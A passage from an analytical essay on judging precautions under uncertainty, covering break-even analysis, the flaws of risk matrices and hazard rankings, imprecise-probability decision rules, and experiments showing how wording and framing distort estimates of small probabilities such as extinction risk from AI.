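A precaution can be judged by the partial averages of its net benefit. Suppose a precaution costs 4, prevents the whole loss from a local accident and halves the loss from a catastrophe. Its net benefit is −4 if there is no accident, 6 if there is a local one and 496 if there is a catastrophe. The partial averages are −4, 1 and 166, so the precaution might be worth less than it costs or far more.

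If the most likely outcome is that nothing goes wrong, a ranking can never justify a precaution that costs money, because the ranking is consistent with a probability of 1 that nothing goes wrong. A ranking can sometimes rule out a precaution, however. If the same precaution cost 200, the partial averages would be −200, −195 and −30, so its expected net benefit would be negative under every set of probabilities that fits the ranking.

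A little numerical information greatly narrows the range of possible expected losses. The highest possible expected loss falls from 337 to about 15 if the catastrophe has a probability of at most 1 per cent, or to about 10 if the local accident is at least 100 times as likely as the catastrophe. The lowest possible expected loss is still zero in both cases, so neither piece of information justifies buying anything.

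### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis calculates the threshold c/(L·r) and, like Lempert and colleagues' method for climate policy, leaves decision-makers to judge whether the probability exceeds it. Farber (2014) observes in *Breaking Bad?* that the analysis is useful to agencies when a regulation addresses harms that are not traded in markets or whose probability is poorly understood. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) quotes White House budget office guidance that recommends the analysis when an agency cannot express important benefits in money.

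The US Department of Homeland Security's 2010 risk lexicon, which the IADC Lexicon reproduces, describes how analysts calculate the lowest probability of attack at which a security policy would pay for itself. It also gives an example in which the unknown is how much a policy would reduce that probability. To cover its costs, the policy would have to make an attack a hundred times less likely. Officials consider this improbable and reject the policy without needing to know its exact effect.

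LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, solved for the same unknown for a real proposal to require more documents from people entering the United States by land. Using an insurance model, they estimated expected losses from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how one values casualties. The rule would have to reduce the risk by 7 to 13 per cent to justify its cost. These figures imply a cost of roughly $350 million a year. If the risk were half as large, the required reduction would double to 14 to 26 per cent.

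The analysis still depended on numerical probabilities, which the insurance model took from experts' judgements of the overall chance of an attack and the relative likelihoods of different cities, targets and weapons. The model also left out losses that commercial insurance does not normally cover, such as damage to government property, so the true break-even point may be lower. LaTourrette and Willis point out that the method shows what a regulation needs to achieve but does not predict what it will achieve.

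The economist Charles Jones supplies the figures for a similar calculation about AI. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Removing a 1 per cent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes in its baseline that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk.

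Suppose the country spends 1 per cent of GDP on reducing the risk every year for ten years, or $8,500 per person in total. On Jones's assumptions, this removes about 3.35 per cent of the risk. The break-even probability is then

8,500 / (10,000,000 × 0.0335) ≈ 2.5 per cent.

Anyone who puts the chance of extinction over the period clearly above 2.5 per cent should support the spending, even if they care only about people alive today. Valuing future generations would lower the threshold.

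Jones's own model gives a much higher figure. For a risk of 1 per cent over ten years, the March 2025 draft recommends spending 15.8 per cent of GDP each year, or about $134,000 per person over the decade. That spending removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The draft appears to count the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. The baseline figures do not justify a large budget, though more effective spending or a higher risk could.

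The threshold for acceptable risk can be as hard to agree on as the probability. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers whether to develop AI if it would bring rapid growth but carry a one-time chance of killing everyone. If a given percentage increase in consumption is always equally valuable, the highest acceptable risk is 33 per cent. If extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer, the limit drops to 2 per cent or less. But if AI would also halve death rates, a risk of about 25 per cent can be acceptable even on the second assumption. Two people who agree that the risk is 10 per cent could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and a better estimate of the probability would not resolve their disagreement.

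### When a matrix does worse than chance

Many organisations set priorities with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. An assessor places each hazard in a cell, often using words such as "unlikely" and "severe", and the cell's colour shows the hazard's priority, with green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can share a cell, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one.

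*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency. The small leak has negligible severity, so its overall rating is medium, while the large one is rated high. Yet the small leak loses about 52 pounds a week, five times as much as the large one.

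Risk matrix ratings are least reliable when the likelier hazards are the less severe ones. Suppose a two-by-two matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each scale at 0.5. A hazard is rated low if both values are below 0.5, high if both are above, and medium otherwise. If the two values add up to 0.75 for every hazard an organisation faces, every hazard rated low has a greater expected loss (likelihood multiplied by severity) than any hazard rated medium.

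| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and minor | 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| Intermediate | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

Every hazard rated medium is then a smaller risk than every hazard rated low. The matrix puts every such pair in the wrong order, while tossing a coin would get about half of them right. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such conditions and, in a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, suggested that the conditions may be common. A technology with frequent small faults and a remote chance of catastrophe fits this pattern.

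Cox also worked out which colour schemes avoid the worst errors, as Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. He required that every red risk be larger than every green one, that a small increase in likelihood and severity never move a hazard straight from green to red, and that equal risks get the same colour as far as a grid allows. Only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three grid meets these conditions. It makes the top-right cell red, the left column and bottom row green, and the remaining cells yellow.

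A hazard in the lowest likelihood band is therefore green, however severe it is. That band includes probabilities so close to zero that even a terrible outcome adds almost nothing to expected loss, so colouring any of its cells red would break the first condition. This is a serious limitation for unprecedented catastrophes, because they may fit only in the lowest band, where a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster gets the same rating as a one-in-a-billion chance.

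### How Britain scores national risks

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026, uses five likelihood bands: below 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1 per cent, 1 to 5 per cent, 5 to 25 per cent, and above 25 per cent. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* explains that each score refers to a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk once assessors have excluded highly unlikely extremes. Impact also has five levels, based on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and security. The register contains 95 risks, counting eight linked scenarios.

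Numerical bands let a planner do more than rank risks. The register gives a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent over five years. If a stockpile of protective equipment is worth buying at any probability above 2 per cent, the band is enough to justify buying it, but if the break-even point is 10 per cent, which falls inside the band, the planner needs a better estimate.

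The bands are wide, though, and do not all cover the same period. Two risks in one of the middle bands can differ in likelihood by a factor of five, and the lowest band has no lower limit. Assessors consider accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious acts over two, because malicious threats change faster. A cyber attack with a 4 per cent chance in two years scores 3. If the threat stayed constant, its chance over five years would be nearly 10 per cent. A flood with that chance would score 4. Someone who compares the scores directly would underestimate the relative likelihood of the attack.

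The guide classifies the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, which the government assesses by a separate method. Officials still consider how AI could affect the events on the register, for instance by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) recommends replacing qualitative rankings with simple quantitative models that managers then review. This advice suits floods, which have long records. For an unprecedented attack, nobody knows the probability that the model would require. Managers could still try different values and see whether the priorities change, which they cannot do with a colour-coded rating.

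### Why a list of priorities can fail

Working down a ranked list of hazards can be the wrong way to spend a budget, even when the probability of every hazard is accurate. *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) showed that this method fails to maximise the benefit when the effects of different measures are uncertain and correlated. Suppose a city expects a terrorist attack that is equally likely to involve explosives or a chemical weapon, and can afford two of three safeguards. Safeguards A and B would each save 100 lives in an attack with explosives and none in a chemical attack. Safeguard C would save 90 lives in a chemical attack and none in an attack with explosives.

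A and B rank highest because each has an expected benefit of 50 lives, against 45 for C. Buying A and B saves either 200 lives or none, depending on which weapon the attackers use. Buying A and C saves at least 90 lives whichever weapon they use. A city that wants to be sure of some protection may reasonably prefer A and C, even though that pair saves an average of 95 lives instead of 100.

The value of C depends on what else the city buys, so a single position in a ranking cannot express it. Cox recommends choosing the whole set of measures together, as an investor chooses a portfolio. This requires more information than a ranking provides, including how the benefits of different measures vary together. If the city cared only about the expected number of lives saved, and the measures' benefits did not overlap, the ranking would be good enough.

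### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Cox criticised matrices for giving similar ratings to very different quantities, but Karnofsky sometimes does this deliberately. His *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) explains why the charity evaluator tends to rate options on several criteria, roughly on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), instead of converting everything into a single measure of good done.

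In Holden Karnofsky's terms, sequence thinking means breaking a decision into questions, making a best guess on each and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking means considering what several perspectives favour and giving more weight to the ones you trust more. A perspective is robust if its conclusion would probably survive more information and better analysis. A perspective that is not robust gets little weight, even if it implies enormous stakes. For example, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

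Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then applies discounts for uncertainty. In his example, the discounts halve the vaccination charity's estimate twice, leaving a quarter of it, and cut the space charity's by 95, 75, 80 and 95 per cent in turn, leaving one part in 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times its rival's, as it easily could be if one counts the people who might someday live in space.

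A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one point in favour of the space charity. Expert opinion, the apparent quality of the two organisations and the better record of vaccine charities all favour the vaccines. The cluster thinker trusts these more and chooses the vaccines, so they can rank the two actions without settling on any probability of space colonisation.

Karnofsky's main argument is that one wrong estimate can ruin the result of a long chain of them. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten conditions for cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, to be worth buying, and put the probability of each at between 50 and 80 per cent. If one of them should have been one in 100,000, the final figure is at least 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models rather than rely mainly on a single uncertain one. He still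 values sequence thinking for discussion and new ideas, because it makes assumptions visible, and he expects the two methods to agree when a calculation is robust.

Cluster thinking is less reliable for unprecedented outcomes because some of the perspectives that usually keep a bad calculation in check, such as track records and what seems normal, are based on experience that doesn't include the outcome. Someone relying on them in 1938 would have seen little reason to worry about nuclear weapons. Cluster thinking also limits the weight of an uncertain argument, so a tenfold increase in the stakes may not change the decision. That is sensible if the figure is a guess, but not if it comes from a sound model. The cluster thinker must still judge how robust each perspective is, and that judgement can be as hard to defend as the probability it replaces.

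### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Another way to handle an unreliable estimate is to keep a set of probabilities and choose by a rule that uses all of them. Suppose an accident at a new kind of plant would cost $1 billion, and engineers can say only that its annual probability is between 0.1 and 5 per cent. The company has three options.

| Option | Expected cost a year at 0.1 per cent | Expected cost a year at 5 per cent |
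|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1 million | $50 million |
| Alarm costing $8 million that halves the risk | $8.5 million | $33 million |
| Shutdown system costing $12 million that removes the risk | $12 million | $12 million |

Under maximality, one option beats another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set, and any option that no other option beats is permitted. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question on an online forum, presents this rule as a natural extension of maximising expected value. Maximality permits all three options here. The alarm has a lower expected cost than the shutdown system at 0.1 per cent and a lower expected cost than doing nothing at 5 per cent, so neither beats it at every probability in the set.

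A stricter rule, E-admissibility, permits only options that are best under at least one probability in the set. Doing nothing is cheapest when the probability is below 1.2 per cent and the shutdown system is cheapest when it is above, so this rule excludes the alarm. The rule unaffected by Elga's argument, which is to choose the option with the highest minimum expected value, selects the shutdown system because its expected cost never exceeds $12 million.

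All three rules give the same answer if the whole range lies on one side of the break-even point of 1.2 per cent. They differ here because the range includes that point, so choosing a rule means choosing how cautious to be. Evidence that raised the lower end of the range above 1.2 per cent would settle the decision under all three rules, but lowering the upper end from 5 to 3 per cent would not.

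### Are long-term priorities undetermined?

For people who want to do the most good over the whole future, the range may almost always include the break-even point. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance about an action's distant effects. Helping someone across a road may change who meets whom and which children are born later, but there is no more reason to expect this to turn out badly than well, so one can ignore these effects. Saving many lives in a poor country may affect population growth, politics and the environment. Here there are reasons to expect good effects and reasons to expect bad ones, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves called this second kind of ignorance complex cluelessness.

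Suppose one programme saves 1,000 more lives than another in the next decade, while the expected difference in their distant effects could be anything from 10,000 lives lost to 10,000 saved. The first programme's overall advantage then ranges from −9,000 to 11,000 lives. Under maximality, neither programme is better. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued that this undermines many priorities that effective altruists defend, since a donor may be free to choose a charity that looks much less effective. Anthony DiGiovanni has extended the worry to consequences that nobody has thought of, for which even the ends of a range would be hard to justify.

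One can avoid this conclusion by rejecting imprecise probabilities, as Elga does, or by adopting a decision rule that settles more cases. Choosing the option with the highest minimum expected utility gives an answer in most cases, but the choice then depends only on the most pessimistic probabilities in the set.

A more modest reply is that the range is narrower than claimed. If two programmes would affect population and politics in similar ways, most of the uncertainty about those effects cancels out in the comparison, just as an error about a shared pump does. This might make two malaria programmes in the same region comparable, but probably not a malaria programme and a programme to make AI safer.

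Maximality also leaves people free to decide on other grounds. A donor may support the programme that saves 1,000 more lives because those lives are the only effect anyone can predict with confidence. But the rule also permits choosing the other programme, so the donor cannot claim that this choice does the most good.

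## Experiments on how people judge small probabilities

Break-even analysis requires someone to judge whether a probability is above or below a threshold. If the threshold is one in 100,000, that person needs some sense of how it differs from one in a million, and few people have practice with risks that small.

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, tested whether members of the public could judge the relative safety of chemical plants when given the likelihood of a serious accident. They also described other risks, such as dying in a car crash, for comparison. People could judge relative safety only with a good deal of context, particularly comparison scenarios with probabilities at various points on the scale, which let them draw on their own feelings about risk.

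The paper explains this with "evaluability", a concept from the psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues. A value is easy to evaluate if people can tell whether it is good or bad without comparing it to another value. An engineer who reads accident statistics every week may find one in a million reassuring and one in 100,000 worrying, while most people see both as very small.

These participants interpreted a probability they were given. With an unprecedented outcome, people may have to estimate the probability themselves, and comparisons with other risks may then change their estimate as well as clarify it.

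### Extinction at 5 per cent or one in 15 million

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, introduces the results of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked experts and experienced forecasters about global catastrophes. Alongside the tournament, the institute put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. Answering in percentages, the graduates gave a median probability of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI.

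The institute then ran a follow-up survey with people from the same sample. It first showed them ten events with known odds, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The institute's tournament report gives the medians from both surveys.

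| Outcome by 2100 | Percentage question | "1 in X" question | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5 per cent | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2 per cent | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |
| Ratio of the first to the second | 2.5 | 2 | |

The follow-up changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so it is unclear which change lowered the estimates. The format may have mattered because people mostly see "1 in X" used for lotteries and freak accidents, while most percentages they see are between 5 and 95. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore write "1 per cent" in one survey and "1 in 10 million" in the other, without noticing that the second figure is 100,000 times smaller. The examples could also have acted as anchors, with people starting from those figures and adjusting too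 little. The median answer of 1 in 15 million is close to the odds given for a newborn becoming president.

Readers who discussed the result below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about whether the "1 in X" format or the rare examples mattered more. One of them suggested testing this by giving some people the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003 per cent for lightning, and giving others the "1 in X" format with only common examples, such as a die landing on five. The first group should give very low estimates if the examples are responsible, and the second group should if the format is. Everyone in the follow-up had also encountered the subject before, so a proper test would assign people to the versions at random.

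Another answer from the graduates fits the percentages much better than the odds. According to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, their median date for human extinction was 2500. If the annual risk stays constant, a 50 per cent chance of extinction by 2500 implies about an 11 per cent chance by 2100. On the same assumption, a chance of 1 in 15 million by 2100 would put the median date about 800 million years away.

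But the graduates' dates are not very reliable either. Their median forecast was that 9 billion more people would be born. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, that total would be reached in about 70 years, some four centuries before 2500. The survey had no question about people's reasons, but one reader suggested that they simply imagined an extinction scenario and guessed a year for it.

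Rethink Priorities (2024) mentions its earlier survey of Americans, in which the median probability given for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15 per cent, although the most common answer was about 1 per cent. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, 395 Americans gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction from any cause within 100 years. The graduates gave the same figure for a slightly shorter period, but it is about a third of the Rethink Priorities median for AI alone.

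Judging by the ratio of the two medians, AI accounted for 40 per cent of the extinction risk in the institute's first survey and 50 per cent in its second, although the estimated risk itself fell by a factor of several hundred thousand. A foundation that has already decided how much to spend on preventing extinction could therefore use either survey to estimate how much of the risk comes from AI. But a government considering a safeguard worth buying only at a probability above one in 10,000 would buy it based on the first survey and not on the second.

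However, the stable ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. Extinction caused by AI is one kind of extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from any cause. The ratio of the two medians also may not be the ratio that any one person had in mind. People who know nothing about AI could produce a stable ratio by guessing that AI accounts for about half of whatever probability of extinction they just gave.

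One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the question format to have a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and the forecasters were used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that if the change of question lowered the experts' estimates by even a few orders of magnitude, it would still make an enormous difference to how people see the risk. The employee added that researchers had hardly studied forecasts of low probabilities, and that the institute had started a project on them.

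### Stories that are too detailed

People often judge how likely an outcome is by how plausible it sounds, and detail makes a story sound more plausible. But each added detail is one more thing that has to happen, so it can't make the story more likely. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when someone judges two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others to estimate the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though their scenario could not happen without the first one also happening. The invasion supplied a reason for the break that the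 shorter description lacked.

The fallacy also affects rankings. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student, and ranked several statements about her by probability. Most ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". They saw both statements and gave no numbers, so the mistake did not come from trouble using percentages.

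In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) cite a 1993 study in which people offered more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes. The second policy also covers terrorism, so it cannot be worth less. The offers do not prove that people thought terrorism more likely than a crash of any kind, because they also reflect how bad people thought the loss would be.

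A panel that ranks unprecedented outcomes can easily make this mistake if its list includes both "a reactor meltdown" and "a cyber attack that disables a reactor's cooling system and leads to a meltdown". Describing every item in the same amount of detail removes much of the temptation, but not all of it, because some outcomes are easier to imagine than others at any level of detail.

### What a list of causes does to an estimate

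In the conjunction fallacy, the added detail narrows an outcome, but detail can also spell out what an outcome already includes. "Engine failure" and "engine failure from a fuel leak, a cracked blade or any other cause" mean the same thing, so they should get the same probability.

Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains why they often do not. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description A has a degree of support s(A), which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

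P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Listing an event's possible causes can increase the support for its description, since people may not have thought of them all. Suppose "the engine fails" has a support of 2 and "the engine works" a support of 8, so the judged probability of failure is 20 per cent. If a list of causes raises the support for failure to 3, the judged probability rises to about 27 per cent, even though nobody has learned how often those causes occur.

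Karmarkar and Kupor, in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, cite evidence from several fields that people judge an event more likely when they see a list of the ways it could happen. Tversky and Koehler found that people gave higher probabilities for fatal natural events when the types of event were listed. Other researchers found that listing the ways a patient might survive raised estimates of survival, and reported similar effects for product failures, financial audits and trial verdicts.

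A list of the ways an outcome could happen can change how people rank two outcomes if only one of them has such a list. If two plants are equally dangerous, the one with the more thorough hazard report may seem riskier. If lists raise the support for both outcomes by the same factor, the ratio between them stays the same, but an accident at either plant still seems more probable than before.

Karmarkar and Kupor found the opposite effect when the list also gave the probability of each cause. In their first experiment, 376 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read that everyone had a 58 per cent chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. They rated how likely people were to catch it by moving a slider from "Not likely at all" to "Extremely likely". The slider showed no numbers, but the researchers recorded its position from 0 to 100.

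Three groups of people read that the total probability of catching an infection from fleas was 58 per cent. Those who read about one type of flea gave an average rating of 56. Those who read that seven types could spread the infection gave a higher average, 61, as support theory predicts. The third group also saw the probability of catching it from each of the seven types, such as 8 per cent, and gave an average of only 48.

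Later experiments repeated the comparison between people who saw one cause and people who saw several causes with their probabilities.

| Outcome | Participants | Stated total | Average rating with one cause | Average rating with several causes and their probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turmeric affects the immune system | 454 | 70 per cent | 76 | 72 |
| A medicine causes a headache | 308 | 70 per cent (one cause) or 70.001 per cent (two causes) | 75 | 69 |
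| Pollen causes inflammation | 400 | 86 per cent | 77 | 70 |

(The headache ratings, which the researchers recorded from 0 to 10, appear here multiplied by ten.)

In the headache experiment, one group read that a medicine gave 70 per cent of people a headache by interacting with a protein. The other group read about the same 70 per cent and a further 0.001 per cent who got a headache through a second protein. The second group thought a headache was less likely, even though the total they were given was higher. They found the information just as credible as the first group did, so distrust of such precise figures does not explain the difference.

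Karmarkar and Kupor suggest that people come closer to averaging the causes than to adding them. Reading that a cause is improbable makes people think of reasons why the outcome might not happen. The effect appeared for benefits as well as harms. It also appeared in a supplementary experiment that used the exact wording of a US National Institutes of Health factsheet on Alzheimer's disease.

Probabilistic risk assessments such as the *Reactor Safety Study* also break a total down into many smaller probabilities. Readers who see all of those small figures may think a core melt is less likely than readers who see only the total do. So if only one of two reactor reports breaks down its total, readers may rank the reactors wrongly. It is unknown whether the effect is as strong for a total of one in 20,000, because all of the totals in these four experiments were between 58 and 86 per cent. It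 may be weaker, because people who already see one in 20,000 as practically zero cannot judge it to be much lower.

### Dividing the possibilities

The number of categories on a list also affects estimates. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people tend to start by giving every listed category an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Their probabilities therefore depend on how somebody else has divided up the possibilities.

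A simple model shows why this matters so much for small probabilities. Suppose there are n categories, and someone's estimate for each is a weighted average of an equal share, 1/n, and the probability b that their knowledge supports:

estimate = w/n + (1 − w)·b.

Even if the weight w on the equal share is only 0.1, the equal share can affect the estimate far more than the person's knowledge does. If b is 0.1 per cent for a catastrophe, the estimate is 5.1 per cent when the only categories are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", and 1.1 per cent when catastrophe is one of ten categories.

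If a second catastrophe on the list of ten has b = 0.001 per cent, its estimate is 1.0 per cent. The person still ranks the two catastrophes correctly, but judges the first to be only 9 per cent more likely than the second when it is really a hundred times more likely. If the list splits the less likely catastrophe into two versions, making eleven categories, the person also gets the ranking wrong, because the two versions together get 1.8 per cent and the more likely catastrophe gets 1.0 per cent.

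Giving all of the IPCC's emissions scenarios equal weight was an extreme case of this, with w equal to 1. The climate researchers could see they were doing this, but someone filling in a survey may not notice that the categories have influenced their answer.

### Estimating probabilities from ratios

Ho and colleagues had climate experts compare two intervals at a time instead of asking them for probabilities. Por and Budescu (2017), in *Eliciting subjective probabilities through pair-wise comparisons*, tested this method on questions that have answers. In their first study, participants estimated the likelihood of joint events, such as a sunny day on which the stock market rises. They gave a direct probability for each event and also compared the events in pairs, saying which was more likely and by how much.

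Por and Budescu convert the comparisons into probabilities by putting the ratios in a grid and taking the geometric mean of each row, which is the nth root of the product of its n entries. They then divide each mean by the sum of all the means, so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose an engineer thinks a battery failure is twice as likely to come from overheating as from a leak, three times as likely to come from a leak as from a crack, and four times as likely to come from overheating as from a crack.

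| | Compared with overheating | Compared with a leak | Compared with a crack | Geometric mean | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56 per cent |
| Leak | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32 per cent |
| Crack | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12 per cent |

The engineer's answers are inconsistent, because the first two ratios imply that overheating is six times as likely as a crack. The method spreads the inconsistency over all three ratios, and the final probabilities make overheating about 4.6 times as likely as a crack. Directly estimating three probabilities that add up to 100 per cent does not check the engineer's judgement in this way. But the check takes time, since 20 outcomes have 190 pairs to compare.

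In a dissertation at Fordham University, Yuyu Fan extended the approach to quantities that can take any value, calling it "ratio judgment and scaling". Fan considers relative judgements easier than direct ones, and proposes the method as a way to reduce several biases of direct methods, such as anchoring and dependence on how one divides the range of values.

Support theory gives a reason to expect some improvement. When someone compares A with B, the ratio of the judged probabilities is s(A)/s(B), which does not depend on how many other categories are on the list. But the descriptions of A and B still matter. If the engineer's question lists five ways a battery can overheat and mentions leaks only in general, the judged ratio of overheating to leaks will probably be too high, and averaging rows cannot correct it.

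The method also works best when the outcomes are not too far apart in likelihood. To get a catastrophe's absolute probability from ratios alone, the assessor has to compare it at some point with an outcome of known probability or with the catastrophe not happening. Asking how many times more likely humanity is to survive the century than to die out is almost the same as asking for X in "1 in X". When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for X, the median answer was 15 million.

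An assessor could instead work in smaller steps, comparing the catastrophe with an event ten times likelier, then comparing that event with one ten times likelier again, until they reach an event with a known frequency. Each step is easier to judge, but the errors accumulate. If each ratio is typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, an estimate built from six ratios is typically wrong by a factor of about five.

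### Dread and relative risk

People may also respond less to the ratio between two probabilities when the outcome frightens them. Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Hsee in which people said how much they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. When the chance of the penalty rose from 1 to 99 per cent, the median payment rose from $1 to $18. For the shock, it rose only from $7 to $10.

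Sunstein and Zeckhauser ran their own experiment on smaller probabilities, using the risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. Harvard law students stated the most they would pay to eliminate a risk of one in 100,000 or one in a million. Some also read a gruesome description of the disease.

| Risk of cancer | Average payment, plain description | Average payment, gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
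| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $211 |

A tenfold difference in risk led to a fourfold difference in payment with the plain description, but to almost no difference with the gruesome one. The groups were small, one with only 13 students, so the exact figures are unreliable. The students also chose from fixed amounts that stopped at "$800 or more". Each student saw only one version, so they lacked the comparisons that Kunreuther and colleagues found people need.

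Heard and Rakow (2022), in *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*, tested whether dread has the same effect when people see ratios. Their graphs showed how many times higher a risk was at different levels of exposure, without giving its absolute level. In the first study, 85 psychology students saw graphs of the risk of lung cancer from smoking and of a car crash from speeding, with identical data for both hazards. Each student rated both hazards at several levels by marking a line, so the researchers could compare the same student's responses to the two.

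The students rated cancer as the greater risk, which may have been reasonable, because a doubled risk of cancer may well be worse than a doubled risk of a crash if cancer is more common or more deadly. But as the relative risk increased, their ratings rose less for cancer than for crashes, which is harder to justify. The cancer ratings still rose substantially, so dread weakened the effect of relative risk but didn't remove it. Part of the difference could come from the rating scale, because ratings that start near the top have less room to rise.

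The second study, with 100 students and staff, compared graphs, tables and single sentences. The weaker response to cancer appeared again overall. When each format was tested separately, it was statistically significant only for people who read single sentences. But a direct test found no significant difference between the formats, so this result does not establish that graphs and tables help. Heard and Rakow acknowledge that their study was too small to detect such a difference reliably. They had better evidence that graphs and tables helped people notice that the risk rose faster with heavier exposure. People who saw one sentence at a time did not notice this.

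Fear may therefore distort a comparison between extinction from AI and extinction from an asteroid, even if the assessor uses no probabilities. If one of the two frightens people more, they may rank it higher for that reason, and they may change their opinion too little when told that it has become three times as likely. Asking people separately how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be gives them at least a chance to notice the difference.

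### From answerable questions to unprecedented ones

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer because they had stated the probability themselves. Nobody can check an estimate of the probability of human extinction that way, but researchers can check whether people contradict themselves, which requires no record of past extinctions. If the same people put the same outcome at 5 per cent and at 1 in 15 million, at least one of the figures must be wrong. Someone who ranks a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts has also made an error.

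A contradiction between answers does not show which one to correct, or by how much. Dividing every percentage estimate of extinction by 750,000 would be a mistake, since the examples in the follow-up survey may have pulled the answers too low. The direction of an error can also depend on details of presentation. In the flea experiment, the same seven causes raised the ratings when presented without their probabilities and lowered them when the probabilities were included.

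The participants were mostly students and online workers, who had little reason to think for long about questions about fleas or arsenic. Engineers who spend months on a risk assessment know more about their subject and can check that their probabilities add up. But the forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment were also professionals, and they still gave the longer story a higher probability.

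Success on answerable questions is even harder to generalize to unprecedented outcomes than failure is. People can compare how often sunny and rainy days occur because they have lived through thousands of both. If pairwise ratios work well for weather and share prices, that shows that the method can extract knowledge people already have, but it cannot make up for their lack of experience with engineered pandemics or advanced AI.

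Assessors can still test how much an answer depends on how they asked for it. They can ask some people for percentages and others for odds, divide the outcomes differently for different groups, and swap which outcomes come with a list of causes. If the ranking stays the same, the wording probably did not produce it, although everyone may share a mistaken belief about the outcomes. If the numerical estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, assessors cannot use them to decide whether to buy the safeguard.

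## What forecasting tournaments and expert surveys show

From 2011 to 2015, volunteers in forecasting tournaments funded by US intelligence agencies assigned probabilities to events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a given date. Unlike most participants in experiments on small probabilities, they had weeks to think and later learned whether they had been right. Their forecasts are the best available evidence on how finely people can judge likelihood, at least for questions settled within a few months.

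### Words and percentages

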